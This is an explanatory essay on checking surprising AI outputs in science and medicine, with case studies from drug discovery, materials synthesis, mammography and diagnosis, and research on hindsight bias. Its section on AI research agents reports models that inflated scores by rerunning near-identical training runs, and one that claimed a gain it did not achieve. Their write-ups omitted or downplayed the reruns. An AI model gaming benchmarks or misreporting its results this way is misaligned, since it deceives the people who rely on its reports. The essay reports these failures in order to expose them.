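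The design is strong because Penadés would have seen at once if Co-Scientist's first hypothesis had disagreed with his result, and no clever explanation could have made it match. But the public would probably never have heard about a wrong hypothesis, and nobody has published a count of how many laboratories tried the same thing and got nothing useful.

The design also produces false rejections whenever the system has a better idea than the laboratory. Penadés said that the other four explanations all made sense, and that his team had never thought of one of them and had started working on it. A strict comparison with the unpublished result would count that idea as a miss. Penadés, a leading expert, found all five explanations sensible, so he could not have used their plausibility to decide which to test first.

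Laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's other suggestions avoid this problem, since nobody knew the results beforehand. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two himself and Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of his worked on human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's did. That is encouraging, but if two of five drugs work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time.

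*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes leukaemia tests in which cancer specialists chose the candidates to test in the laboratory from 30 that the system had ranked highly. Any success therefore belongs partly to the specialists. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish without helping patients, and the paper calls these cell experiments a viability check that cannot replace clinical assessment.

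### Auditing a report one statement at a time

An AI system can now produce far more claims in a night than a laboratory can test in a year, so evaluators may check only a sample of its statements. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Kosmos* for the system of the same name, built by Edison Scientific. Kosmos takes a dataset and a research goal, runs for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites either code that Kosmos wrote or a published paper.

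The researchers took 102 statements from three reports and sent them to specialists, who did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The specialists marked a statement as supported if their own analysis reproduced it or they found backing in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Kind of statement | Checked | Supported | Share |
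|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

A surprising discovery would usually appear among the interpretations, which scored lowest. There were only 19 of them, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The overall figure of 79.4% is therefore a poor guide to whether a report's main conclusion is right. If a conclusion depends on two data analyses, one claim from the literature and one interpretation, and errors occur independently at the measured rates, all four will be sound only 35% of the time.

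Withholding Kosmos's code was a good decision because it made evaluators work out the answer independently. Evaluators who read an existing analysis can easily repeat its mistakes. If Kosmos had miscalculated an average or misreported a paper, this audit would have had a good chance of revealing it.

Repeating an analysis on the same data doesn't reveal errors in the data, because both analyses would contain them. Mitchener and colleagues describe a Kosmos run on chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice. Kosmos's estimates for the 15 most affected substances matched those of the original researchers almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). Both analyses used the same measurements from the same mice, so the match shows that Kosmos handled the data correctly, but not that another group of mice would respond the same way.

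In the same run, Kosmos concluded that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't settle this, because the measurements show how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the brains were producing it. A specialist who repeated the calculation would get the same numbers and might mark the statement as supported. Only a new experiment that tracked production over time could show that the conclusion was wrong.

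### Finding out what a robot has made

Evaluators can check a claim about a new material by examining a physical sample. In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in Nature that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days. Computer models had predicted the compounds. Software selected the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software classified each attempt as a success or failure.

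To identify a powder, chemists shine X-rays through it. Regular layers of atoms scatter the rays at particular angles, which produces a pattern of peaks. The chemists calculate the pattern that a proposed crystal structure would give and adjust the structure's details until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. The A-Lab automated this fitting.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the claimed successes and concluded that none was a new material. They found that the automated fitting of X-ray diffraction data was unreliable and that the predictions had neglected disorder. For example, a predicted crystal might have iron and manganese atoms alternating in neat rows. If the furnace instead produces a crystal where the two metals occupy the same sites at random, most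 of the diffraction peaks will be in the same places. The ordered crystal should also produce a few weak peaks, and their absence reveals the difference. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed compounds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted ones.

The software used a reasonable measure of fit, but the score depended mostly on peaks that the new and known structures share. A good overall fit was therefore nearly as likely for a wrong identification as for a right one. Someone checking such a claim should first identify which peaks would differ if the material were already known, and then look only at those.

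Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, conceded that a person could have fitted the patterns better, but said that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. A robot that can work out a recipe and make a usable powder is valuable even if the compound is decades old. But the paper had called the materials "novel", which Ceder's defence does not address, and the critics had the better evidence on that question. Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, has since been widely quoted, for instance in Griffin's *Google’s latest AI upgrade gives scientists superpowers* (2025), as having found that none of the materials was new.

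Outside chemists found this error within months because the measured patterns were available for them to fit again. If the A-Lab team had published only a list of successes, Leeman and colleagues would have had to make the compounds themselves to check it.

### A trial with a placebo group

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose a protein to block, TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports the first trial of whether the drug helps patients.

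In the trial, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, with 17 or 18 people in each group. The trial mainly tested safety, and the proportion of patients with side effects was similar across the groups. The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval: 10.9 to 185.9 mL) and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group (95% confidence interval: a fall of 116.1 mL to a rise of 75.6 mL).

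The comparison that matters is with the placebo, though people often quote the first interval because it excludes zero. The difference from placebo is about 119 mL. A rough calculation from the two published intervals puts it between −11 and 248 mL, so the trial doesn't quite rule out that the drug has no effect.

A drug with no effect would beat the placebo by this much in any one group about 4% of the time, and in at least one of three groups up to 11% of the time. The result is weak evidence that the AI was right, though it is a good reason to run a larger trial.

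The trial could also have missed a useful drug. With groups this small, a drug that preserved 100 mL of lung capacity would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time. If rentosertib had shown no benefit, that result would have been weak evidence that the AI had chosen the wrong protein.

Even a large, successful trial would not establish Insilico's claim that its drug helps patients by blocking TNIK, since the molecule might also act on something else. Random assignment makes it unlikely that healthier patients happened to get the drug, and a placebo group accounts for the improvement people feel when they expect to get better, but neither shows how the drug works. To check that, researchers would need to measure TNIK's activity in patients and see whether those with the largest drop improved most.

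### Ratings before and after the work was done

Most AI research ideas never reach an experiment, because someone has to choose which ones to fund. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how well expert judgments at that stage hold up once the ideas are carried out. In an earlier study, specialists rated research ideas from human experts and from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which, and scored the AI's ideas higher. In the new study, 43 researchers each chose a topic and were randomly assigned one of those ideas within it. Each spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Another group of specialists reviewed the papers, again without knowing which ideas were the AI's.

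| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The human ideas serve as a control, since reviewers might have been harsher on finished papers than on proposals. The overall score for human ideas fell by 0.6 points, but the score for AI ideas fell by 2.0, so harsher reviewing explains less than a third of the AI ideas' drop. The AI ideas' lead should have lasted if the first reviewers had been right to prefer them, but it disappeared on every measure.

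The evidence that the human ideas turned out better is weaker. The difference in final scores is significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation. But four or five reviewers read each paper, so the reviews are not all independent. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the differences in final scores was significant.

The individual scores are more discouraging for anyone choosing between proposals. Ratings of ideas before and after they were carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. A funder who supported the AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting would have done slightly worse than one who picked at random. The funder would also have turned down some ideas that worked, and those mistakes would normally stay hidden because nobody carries out rejected ideas.

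Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the ideas would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Once the work was done, reviewers had results to judge and could see that one method barely beat a simple alternative, that another was expensive to run, and that a third had never been compared with earlier methods.

Some AI ideas may have done worse because researchers changed them. In six cases, the AI had proposed having native speakers or experts judge the results, but the researchers used an automatic judge to save time and money. Excluding those six did not change the conclusions. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the AI system dates from 2024, so the size of the drop may differ for biology or for current models.

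### AI write-ups that overstated the results

AI systems can now propose research ideas, carry them out and write the papers. One way to judge such a paper is to submit it to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, explain why an acceptance would prove little. When two committees at the AI conference NeurIPS assessed the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those accepted.

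Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked original authors to review the papers it wrote. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running costs, and extra computing power for experiments. It did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The reviewers scored one of its papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

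One question was how to detect that new data differ from the data a certain kind of model was built for. The agent tried six statistics from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The result covers only the six statistics tested, and another internal signal might work.

The agent could have known this, because its own automated reviewer had objected that six hand-designed statistics could not establish the claim. That reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. In response, the agent added caveats and narrowed its claims but did not try a better experiment. Another automated reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

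Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid experiments or misrepresented data, and the code reproduced every number in the papers. Repetition is very useful for catching lucky results in psychology, but it would not have exposed the main fault here. Anyone who reran these experiments would have got the same failures and could have drawn the same unjustified conclusion.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Both facts could have made them reject good work. The study couldn't test this directly, because neither paper was good enough to show whether they would accept a good one. But a false rejection is unlikely here, because the reviewers' main objections matched those of the agents' own automated reviewer, and a second run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

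A reviewer's taste matters less when results are judged against a numerical target. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a method for training language models that would beat a strong existing method. They compared the models' inventions with a method that human researchers had published too recently for the models to have seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of graphics processor time.

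GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's improvement, but its method slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only legitimate gains, the figure fell to 15%. That gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement but reported one.

Both models had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs, which takes advantage of the winner's curse. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its reruns at all. Both write-ups described their methods at length but said little about the earlier work behind them.

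A new set of runs, with the number fixed in advance, would expose this kind of false improvement because the gain would shrink or vanish. Reading the write-ups carefully could not have revealed it, since the sentences were mostly true and the problem was what they left out. Owen and Bye found it by checking the submissions against the models' transcripts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly warns that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer cannot be trusted on its own. It identifies three kinds of failure by giving reviewers the research files as well as the finished paper.

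## Medical findings that contradicted the doctors

To find out whether an AI system's surprising finding was right, doctors usually have to wait and see whether the disease appears, because they can't rerun a patient's history the way researchers can repeat a training run. Breast screening suits this kind of check because the same women come back every two years and hospitals keep the old images.

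### AI marks on old mammograms

In Norway's screening programme, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. AI systems that read mammograms give each one a risk score and mark suspicious spots. When an AI system marks a spot that both radiologists cleared, evaluators normally count it as a false alarm unless cancer is later found there.

In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI) on screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) ran two AI systems on 130,031 stored mammograms from 42,371 women screened at one Norwegian hospital between 2008 and 2018. Slightly less than 90% of the mammograms with the top 5% of scores were not from cancer cases. A high score was still informative, because radiologists found cancer at only 739 of the 129,385 screenings that were fit for analysis. A top score therefore raised the probability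 of cancer from 0.6% to a little over 10%. But the programme currently recalls 3.3% of women for more tests. Recalling everyone with a top score would increase recalls by about half, and nearly nine in ten of the women recalled would not have cancer.

The team then reviewed 120 false alarms. In each, both systems had given a top score, both radiologists had seen nothing suspicious, and the woman had stayed free of cancer for up to six years. About 70% of the AI marks were on calcifications, small calcium deposits that are also common in healthy breasts. The reviewers rated 93% of these cases as negative when they had the woman's earlier mammograms and 58% when they did not. Earlier images probably helped because a deposit that has not changed in two years is less worrying. A radiologist can therefore have good reason to overrule the AI based on information that is not in the marked image.

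In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026), most of the same researchers worked in the other direction, from known cancers back to earlier marks. They studied 281 women whose cancer was found at a screening and who had also attended the two previous screenings. From this group, they selected the women whom an AI system had scored in the top 10% at both earlier screenings.

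| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer and two earlier screenings | 281 | 281 |
| High score both four and two years earlier | 43 | 47 |
| Mark at the site of the later cancer, four years earlier | 26 | 27 |
| Mark at the site of the later cancer, two years earlier | 35 | 35 |

Four years before the diagnosis, system A had marked the right place in about 60% of the women it had flagged twice. Those correctly marked cases make up only 9% of all 281 women, but the count leaves out any woman with a high score at just one of the earlier screenings.

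The location matters because the AI can give a high score to a woman who has cancer but mark the wrong spot. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 women with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips whose cancers appeared after radiologists had cleared their screening exams. The AI had given ten of them an intermediate or high score, but marked the later cancer in only three and a different part of the breast in seven. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have credited the AI with ten early warnings instead of three.

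A study that starts from cancers also can't measure what share of the dismissed marks turned into cancer. Suppose radiologists dismiss one AI mark for each of 1,000 women, and 40 of the women later develop cancer at the marked spot. Researchers who start from those 40 cancers will find that the AI was right every time, even though it was wrong about 96% of the 1,000 marks.

Even the 40 would need a comparison group, because cancer also follows radiologists' false alarms more often than chance. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Cancer risk after false-positive mammography differs by patient*, women with a false alarm at screening later developed breast cancer at 1.61 times the rate of other women, and more often on the side that caused the alarm. Some breasts may look suspicious to both radiologists and AI and also carry a higher risk. A later cancer is therefore weak evidence that the AI saw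 something radiologists can't.

### What would have happened with the AI

The Norwegian studies ran AI systems on stored images and nobody acted on the marks, so the outcome without AI is known. The women went home, and radiologists found the cancers two or four years later. It is difficult to know what would have happened if a radiologist had seen the marks at the time.

Two radiologists reviewed the old images, knowing where each cancer had appeared. They judged that 89% of the examinations from four years earlier that either system had marked correctly showed nothing at that spot, or only vague signs that would probably not have led to a recall. Given hindsight bias, the original readers probably saw even less. A woman recalled because of such a mark might have had a biopsy that caught a tiny tumour, but she might equally have had an ultrasound that showed nothing and gone home reassured.

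The same doubt affects interval cancers, which appear between screenings. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, an AI system had given its highest score to 122 of 305 such cancers. Four radiologists reviewed 120 of these and found that the AI had marked the right place in 93, but they thought the original readers had missed a visible cancer in only 13. If radiologists acted only on what they could see after looking at a mark, the AI would have helped in roughly 13 cases. If they had trusted every mark, it might have helped in as many as 93, but they would also have recalled many healthy women.

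### The MASAI trial

A randomized trial can answer questions that follow-up leaves unanswered, because it compares both options at the same time in similar groups of people. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) report on the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, one or two radiologists read each mammogram, depending on the AI's risk score, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

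HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Interval cancers, which surface between screenings, are a more demanding measure than the number of cancers found at screening. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the woman. A system that was good at finding only those would increase the number of cancers found at screening without helping anybody, but it would not reduce the number of interval cancers.

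ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The trial does not show that. The two rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, and a rough calculation from those counts puts the true effect anywhere between 35% fewer interval cancers and 18% more. The trial does show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin the researchers had fixed in advance. That is still a valuable result, because the AI also reduced the radiologists' workload.

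The evidence is stronger for sensitivity, which here means the share of cancers that screening caught, out of those it caught plus the interval cancers. The medical reference service epocrates gives 73.8% for the group without AI and reports that the AI group did better (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection did not lead to more false alarms. But finding harmless tumours also raises sensitivity, because they count as cancers caught. The number of interval cancers is a safer guide to benefit, although that result is less certain.

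Women were randomly assigned to AI, so the groups should differ only in how their mammograms were read. The comparison also includes how the radiologists used the AI's marks, including any good ones they ignored or bad ones they followed, as doctors in experiments sometimes do. But it can't vindicate any single mark, because if the AI marked a tumour and a radiologist then found it, two radiologists working without AI might have found it too. MASAI supports the claim that a screening programme can safely use this system, but not that the system was right about a particular woman when her doctors were wrong.

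### Diagnosing published cases

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has not had a trial of this kind. It uses a language model to play a panel of five doctors, one of whom looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. In a study published in Science in October 2026, it found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

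*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation. The person or program being tested gets two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A separate language model with the full case file supplies the answers. If the published case doesn't include a requested test, this model invents a result that fits the case, because replying "not available" would reveal that the test wasn't on the expected path to the diagnosis.

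The model that generates invented results also has access to the diagnosis, so those results could contain hints. Physicians checked 508 of its replies, real and invented, and found eight that were potentially problematic but none that gave the diagnosis away. A third model marked an answer as correct if treatment would have been largely the same as for the published diagnosis. When physicians regraded 112 answers, they disagreed with the model's grade on five, and in four of those the grade had been too strict. The scores therefore seem to be a fair record of who reached the published diagnosis.

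The headline result depends more on which doctors the system is compared with. Nori and colleagues reported that physicians were 20% accurate and described their system as four times as accurate. Compared with doctors who can look things up, as doctors normally can, the 2026 version is a little over twice as accurate. Those doctors were also generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would send many of these patients to specialists.

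Published cases also differ from ordinary clinic patients because editors select them. Suppose a patient's symptoms are ten times as likely with a certain rare disease as with a common one. If the two diseases appear equally often among a journal's cases, the rare disease is the right diagnosis 91% of the time. If a clinic sees 200 patients with the common disease for every one with the rare disease, the odds are 10 to 200, and the rare disease is the right diagnosis only 5% of the time. A system that diagnoses the rare disease whenever it sees these symptoms could therefore be very accurate on the journal's cases but send 19 in 20 clinic patients with the same symptoms for unnecessary tests.

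Published cases also come with a final diagnosis, whereas many patients in a clinic recover before anyone knows what was wrong, or have nothing wrong with them. Suspecting the common illness first works well for most of a doctor's own patients, but it will lower the doctor's score on journal cases.

This seems to explain only part of MAI-DxO's lead, which shrank from 47 percentage points to 33 on the emergency cases but was still large. Physicians did better on these more typical cases, as expected, while MAI-DxO did slightly worse. One possible reason is that emergency doctors often have to record a diagnosis before it is certain, which would make the reference standard less reliable. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a different study of emergency diagnosis, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%.

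Early in a case, a doctor also needs to list the illnesses a patient might have, because a dangerous one may have to be ruled out before a likelier one is confirmed. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, which found that language models were very accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at making this list.

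No patient's treatment depended on the answers in Microsoft's simulation, so the scores can't show whether using the system would improve patients' health. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the study will test how well the system sorts patients in emergency waiting rooms. The researchers will have to decide what to do when the AI and the physicians disagree.

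### Re-examining only the disagreements

In diagnostics, sending only the disagreements to a better test, such as a biopsy, is called discrepant analysis. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, published in 1998, shows that it usually makes the new test look better than it is. The FDA, the US drug and device regulator, covers the problem in an appendix to its guidance for manufacturers, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*.

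In a hypothetical example, an AI system and a panel of doctors each judge whether 1,000 patients have cancer. Each is right for 900 patients, and their errors are independent. The hospital first scores the AI against the panel's majority view, which serves as the reference standard. It then orders biopsies, which are assumed never to be wrong, for the patients on whom the AI and the panel disagree.

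| | Patients | AI's score against the panel | AI's score after the biopsies | Truth about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | Right | Right | Right |
| Only the AI right | 90 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Only the panel right | 90 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Both wrong | 10 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| AI's accuracy | 1,000 | 82% | 91% | 90% |

The AI's measured accuracy rises from 82% to 91%, although the AI has not changed. The 82% was too low because the panel's mistakes counted against the AI, and the 91% is too high because nobody checked the ten cases where the AI and the panel made the same mistake.

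The procedure has a worse fault than a one-point overestimate. Every patient who gets a biopsy is first counted as an error for the AI, so the biopsies can raise its score but never lower it. If the hospital had replaced the 180 biopsies with coin tosses, half would have favored the AI on average, and its measured accuracy would still have risen to 91%.

The overestimate grows if the AI and the doctors tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the panel shares 50 of the AI's 100 errors and is still right 90% of the time overall. The AI then agrees with the panel on 900 patients, so its first score is 90%, which happens to be correct. The biopsies of the 100 disagreements raise the score to 95%, which makes it less accurate.

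AI systems and radiologists often make the same errors. Of the 305 interval cancers in the Norwegian review, 183 had not received the AI's highest score, and radiologists had also passed those mammograms. People who look for dismissed AI marks that later proved right will not find these cases. This bias especially affects surprising outputs, because those are the ones people re-examine.

To avoid the bias, the hospital should also check a fairly large random sample of the patients on whom the AI and the panel agreed. In the first example, a random tenth of the 820 agreements would miss all ten shared errors about 35% of the time, while a random half would almost always include some. If a biopsy is hard to justify for patients who seem healthy, the hospital can follow them for years instead. If neither is possible, it can report that the AI agreed with the panel on 82% of patients, without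 calling that figure accuracy.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

A better reference standard shows whether an answer was right, but a right answer can still be a poor guide to treatment. In the 1990s, American researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. Doctors found this absurd, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

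The pattern in the records was real. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, later explained that hospitals knew asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often put patients with both straight into intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than average.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 12 in 100 pneumonia patients with asthma die if sent home and 5 in 100 die if treated in intensive care, while 8 in 100 other patients die with ordinary treatment. The model would correctly predict a lower death rate for the asthma patients, and new records from the same hospitals would confirm it every year as long as doctors kept sending those patients to intensive care. But if a hospital sent them home because of the prediction, more than twice as many would die.

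Caruana's neural network was the most accurate model the project tested on past records. The team still decided against using it on patients because nobody could inspect what it had learned. They could see the asthma rule in the simpler model and remove it, but the network might have contained similar rules that no one would have thought to look for.

A vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written question, can also be right for a bad reason. For instance, it might be given a chest X-ray and asked whether it shows a collapsed lung. If 80% of the X-rays that come with this question in a test show one, a model that always answers yes will score 80% on the question without using the image. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) makes the general point that a correct answer cannot show that a model used the image if nobody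 varies the image.

The simplest way to test whether a model relies on an image is to remove it. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) used 60 questions from Italy's state medical exam, all chosen because they require the image. Four models answered each question and explained their reasoning, once with the real image and once with a blank one. According to *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), using the blank image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 25%, but lowered the other three models' accuracy by less than 10%, or at most about six answers each.

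Such a result doesn't always mean that the model did something wrong. Exam questions describe the patient's age, symptoms and history, from which a good doctor could sometimes guess the diagnosis. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* therefore included two language models that received only the text. On questions that needed the image, every system that used images beat these controls, though the systems relied on the image more for some findings than for others. So the models can read X-rays, but an evaluator can't assume that they used the X-ray for any particular answer.

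Grading a model's reasoning as well as its answer makes it easier to detect that the image was missing. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), blank images reduced five models' accuracy by roughly 25% and their reasoning scores by 30% to 51%. The models could still recall general medical facts and sometimes reached the right answer, but could not connect those facts to the patient.

An average can also hide changes that offset each other. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right with the images and 60 right without them. It may have ignored the images, or it may have gained 15 correct answers with them and lost 15 others. *JMed48k* (2026) separates these possibilities by counting how many of 2,579 questions from Japanese licensing exams each model got right both times, only with the image, only without it, or neither time.

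*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* uses a subtler change than a blank image, which makes it obvious that something is missing. The researchers erased only the lesion, the visible sign of disease, and kept the rest of the image and the question the same. As the title says, the models' answers persisted. Physicians read some of the edited images without knowing which ones had been altered. To address the objection that no clinic uses edited images, the researchers also included unedited images of the same patient with and without the finding.

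In a clinic, it is easy to miss that a model is answering from the question alone, because a doctor who asks about a collapsed lung usually suspects one already. The model's answer will match that suspicion whether or not the lung has collapsed, so a match should not make the doctor more confident.

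## Experiments on judging a decision after the result is known

People who judge a surprising output usually already know how it turned out. Psychologists have measured how this knowledge changes judgments by giving different people the same material with different endings.

### One war with four endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), reprinted in a medical journal, describes the best-known experiments, which date from 1975. Baruch Fischhoff had students in Israel read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence giving the outcome. Each of the four got a different outcome, so three of them read a false one. Everyone then estimated from the passage how likely each outcome had been.

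Students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave that result a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who had read no ending. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four endings each. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubles the odds.

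Raising an estimate after learning the result can be sensible. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of someone who draws two red and two blue balls from an urn with an unknown mixture, then draws another blue one. That person should now think blue more likely than before. Similarly, learning how the war ended might have taught students how such wars tend to go.

Fischhoff's second experiment shows that this can't be the whole explanation. He gave 80 students the passages with an ending and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. All the groups were now estimating the same thing, so their answers for the four endings should have added up to about 100%. One passage described a therapy patient called Mrs Dewar:

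| Ending | Estimate by people who read no ending | Estimate by people who read this ending and tried to ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.6% | 36.4% |
| 2 | 15.8% | 28.8% |
| 3 | 23.4% | 34.9% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 52.8% |
| Total | 100% | 153% |

Across all the passages, students overestimated what they would have said by an average of 9.2 points, so trying to ignore the ending made little difference. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and overestimated them by 8.7 points.

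The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a scale of one to seven. Students who believed the British had won gave 5.8 to the fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. People could find facts in the passage to explain whichever ending they had read, including the false ones.

Someone judging an AI system risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an output had a 5% chance of being right and then passes a check that multiplies the odds by 9. Its chance of being right should rise to 32%. If the evaluator estimates the starting odds only after seeing the output pass, and hindsight doubles that estimate, the final probability will be 49%.

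Later studies suggest that hindsight bias is real but often smaller than in Fischhoff's experiments. Psychologists usually measure the effect with *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. If answers are normally distributed, a *d* of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. An earlier review of 122 studies, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's *The hindsight bias* (1991), found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. The true average may be lower, because most of the studies in the 2004 analysis had been published, and journals are more likely to accept positive results.

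Direct replications of Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, reproduced the effect with 890 people. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives the average *d* as 0.60. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a *d* of 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The atlas also lists a failed replication from 2024, which may not be independent of the Brazilian study, since both also examined depressive symptoms. These results suggest that hindsight shifts an evaluator's judgments by a modest and fairly unpredictable amount.

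### Whether a surprising result would repeat

*On the psychology of experimental surprises*, published by Slovic and Fischhoff in 1977, is about a situation closer to that of someone reading about an AI discovery. They wanted to know whether people are right to dismiss a scientific finding as obvious. Participants read descriptions of experiments, including one in which researchers inject a virgin rat with blood from a rat that has just given birth, then see whether the virgin rat behaves like a mother towards the newborn pups.

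One group learned what had happened to the first animal in an experiment and estimated how likely the result was to repeat. The other group knew only that the experiment was planned, so they imagined each possible result and estimated how likely it would be to repeat if it occurred. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who knew the result found it less surprising and thought it more likely to repeat.

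The design rules out the explanation that people learned something from the result. If one rat's behaviour is good evidence about the next ten, it is equally good evidence for a reader who is asked to suppose that it happened, so the two groups should have given the same answer. Instead, readers who were told the result were more confident, though the experiment gave them no reason to be, and such confidence can lead to false acceptances. Chen and colleagues also repeated this study, with 608 people, and FORRT records a *d* of 0.40.

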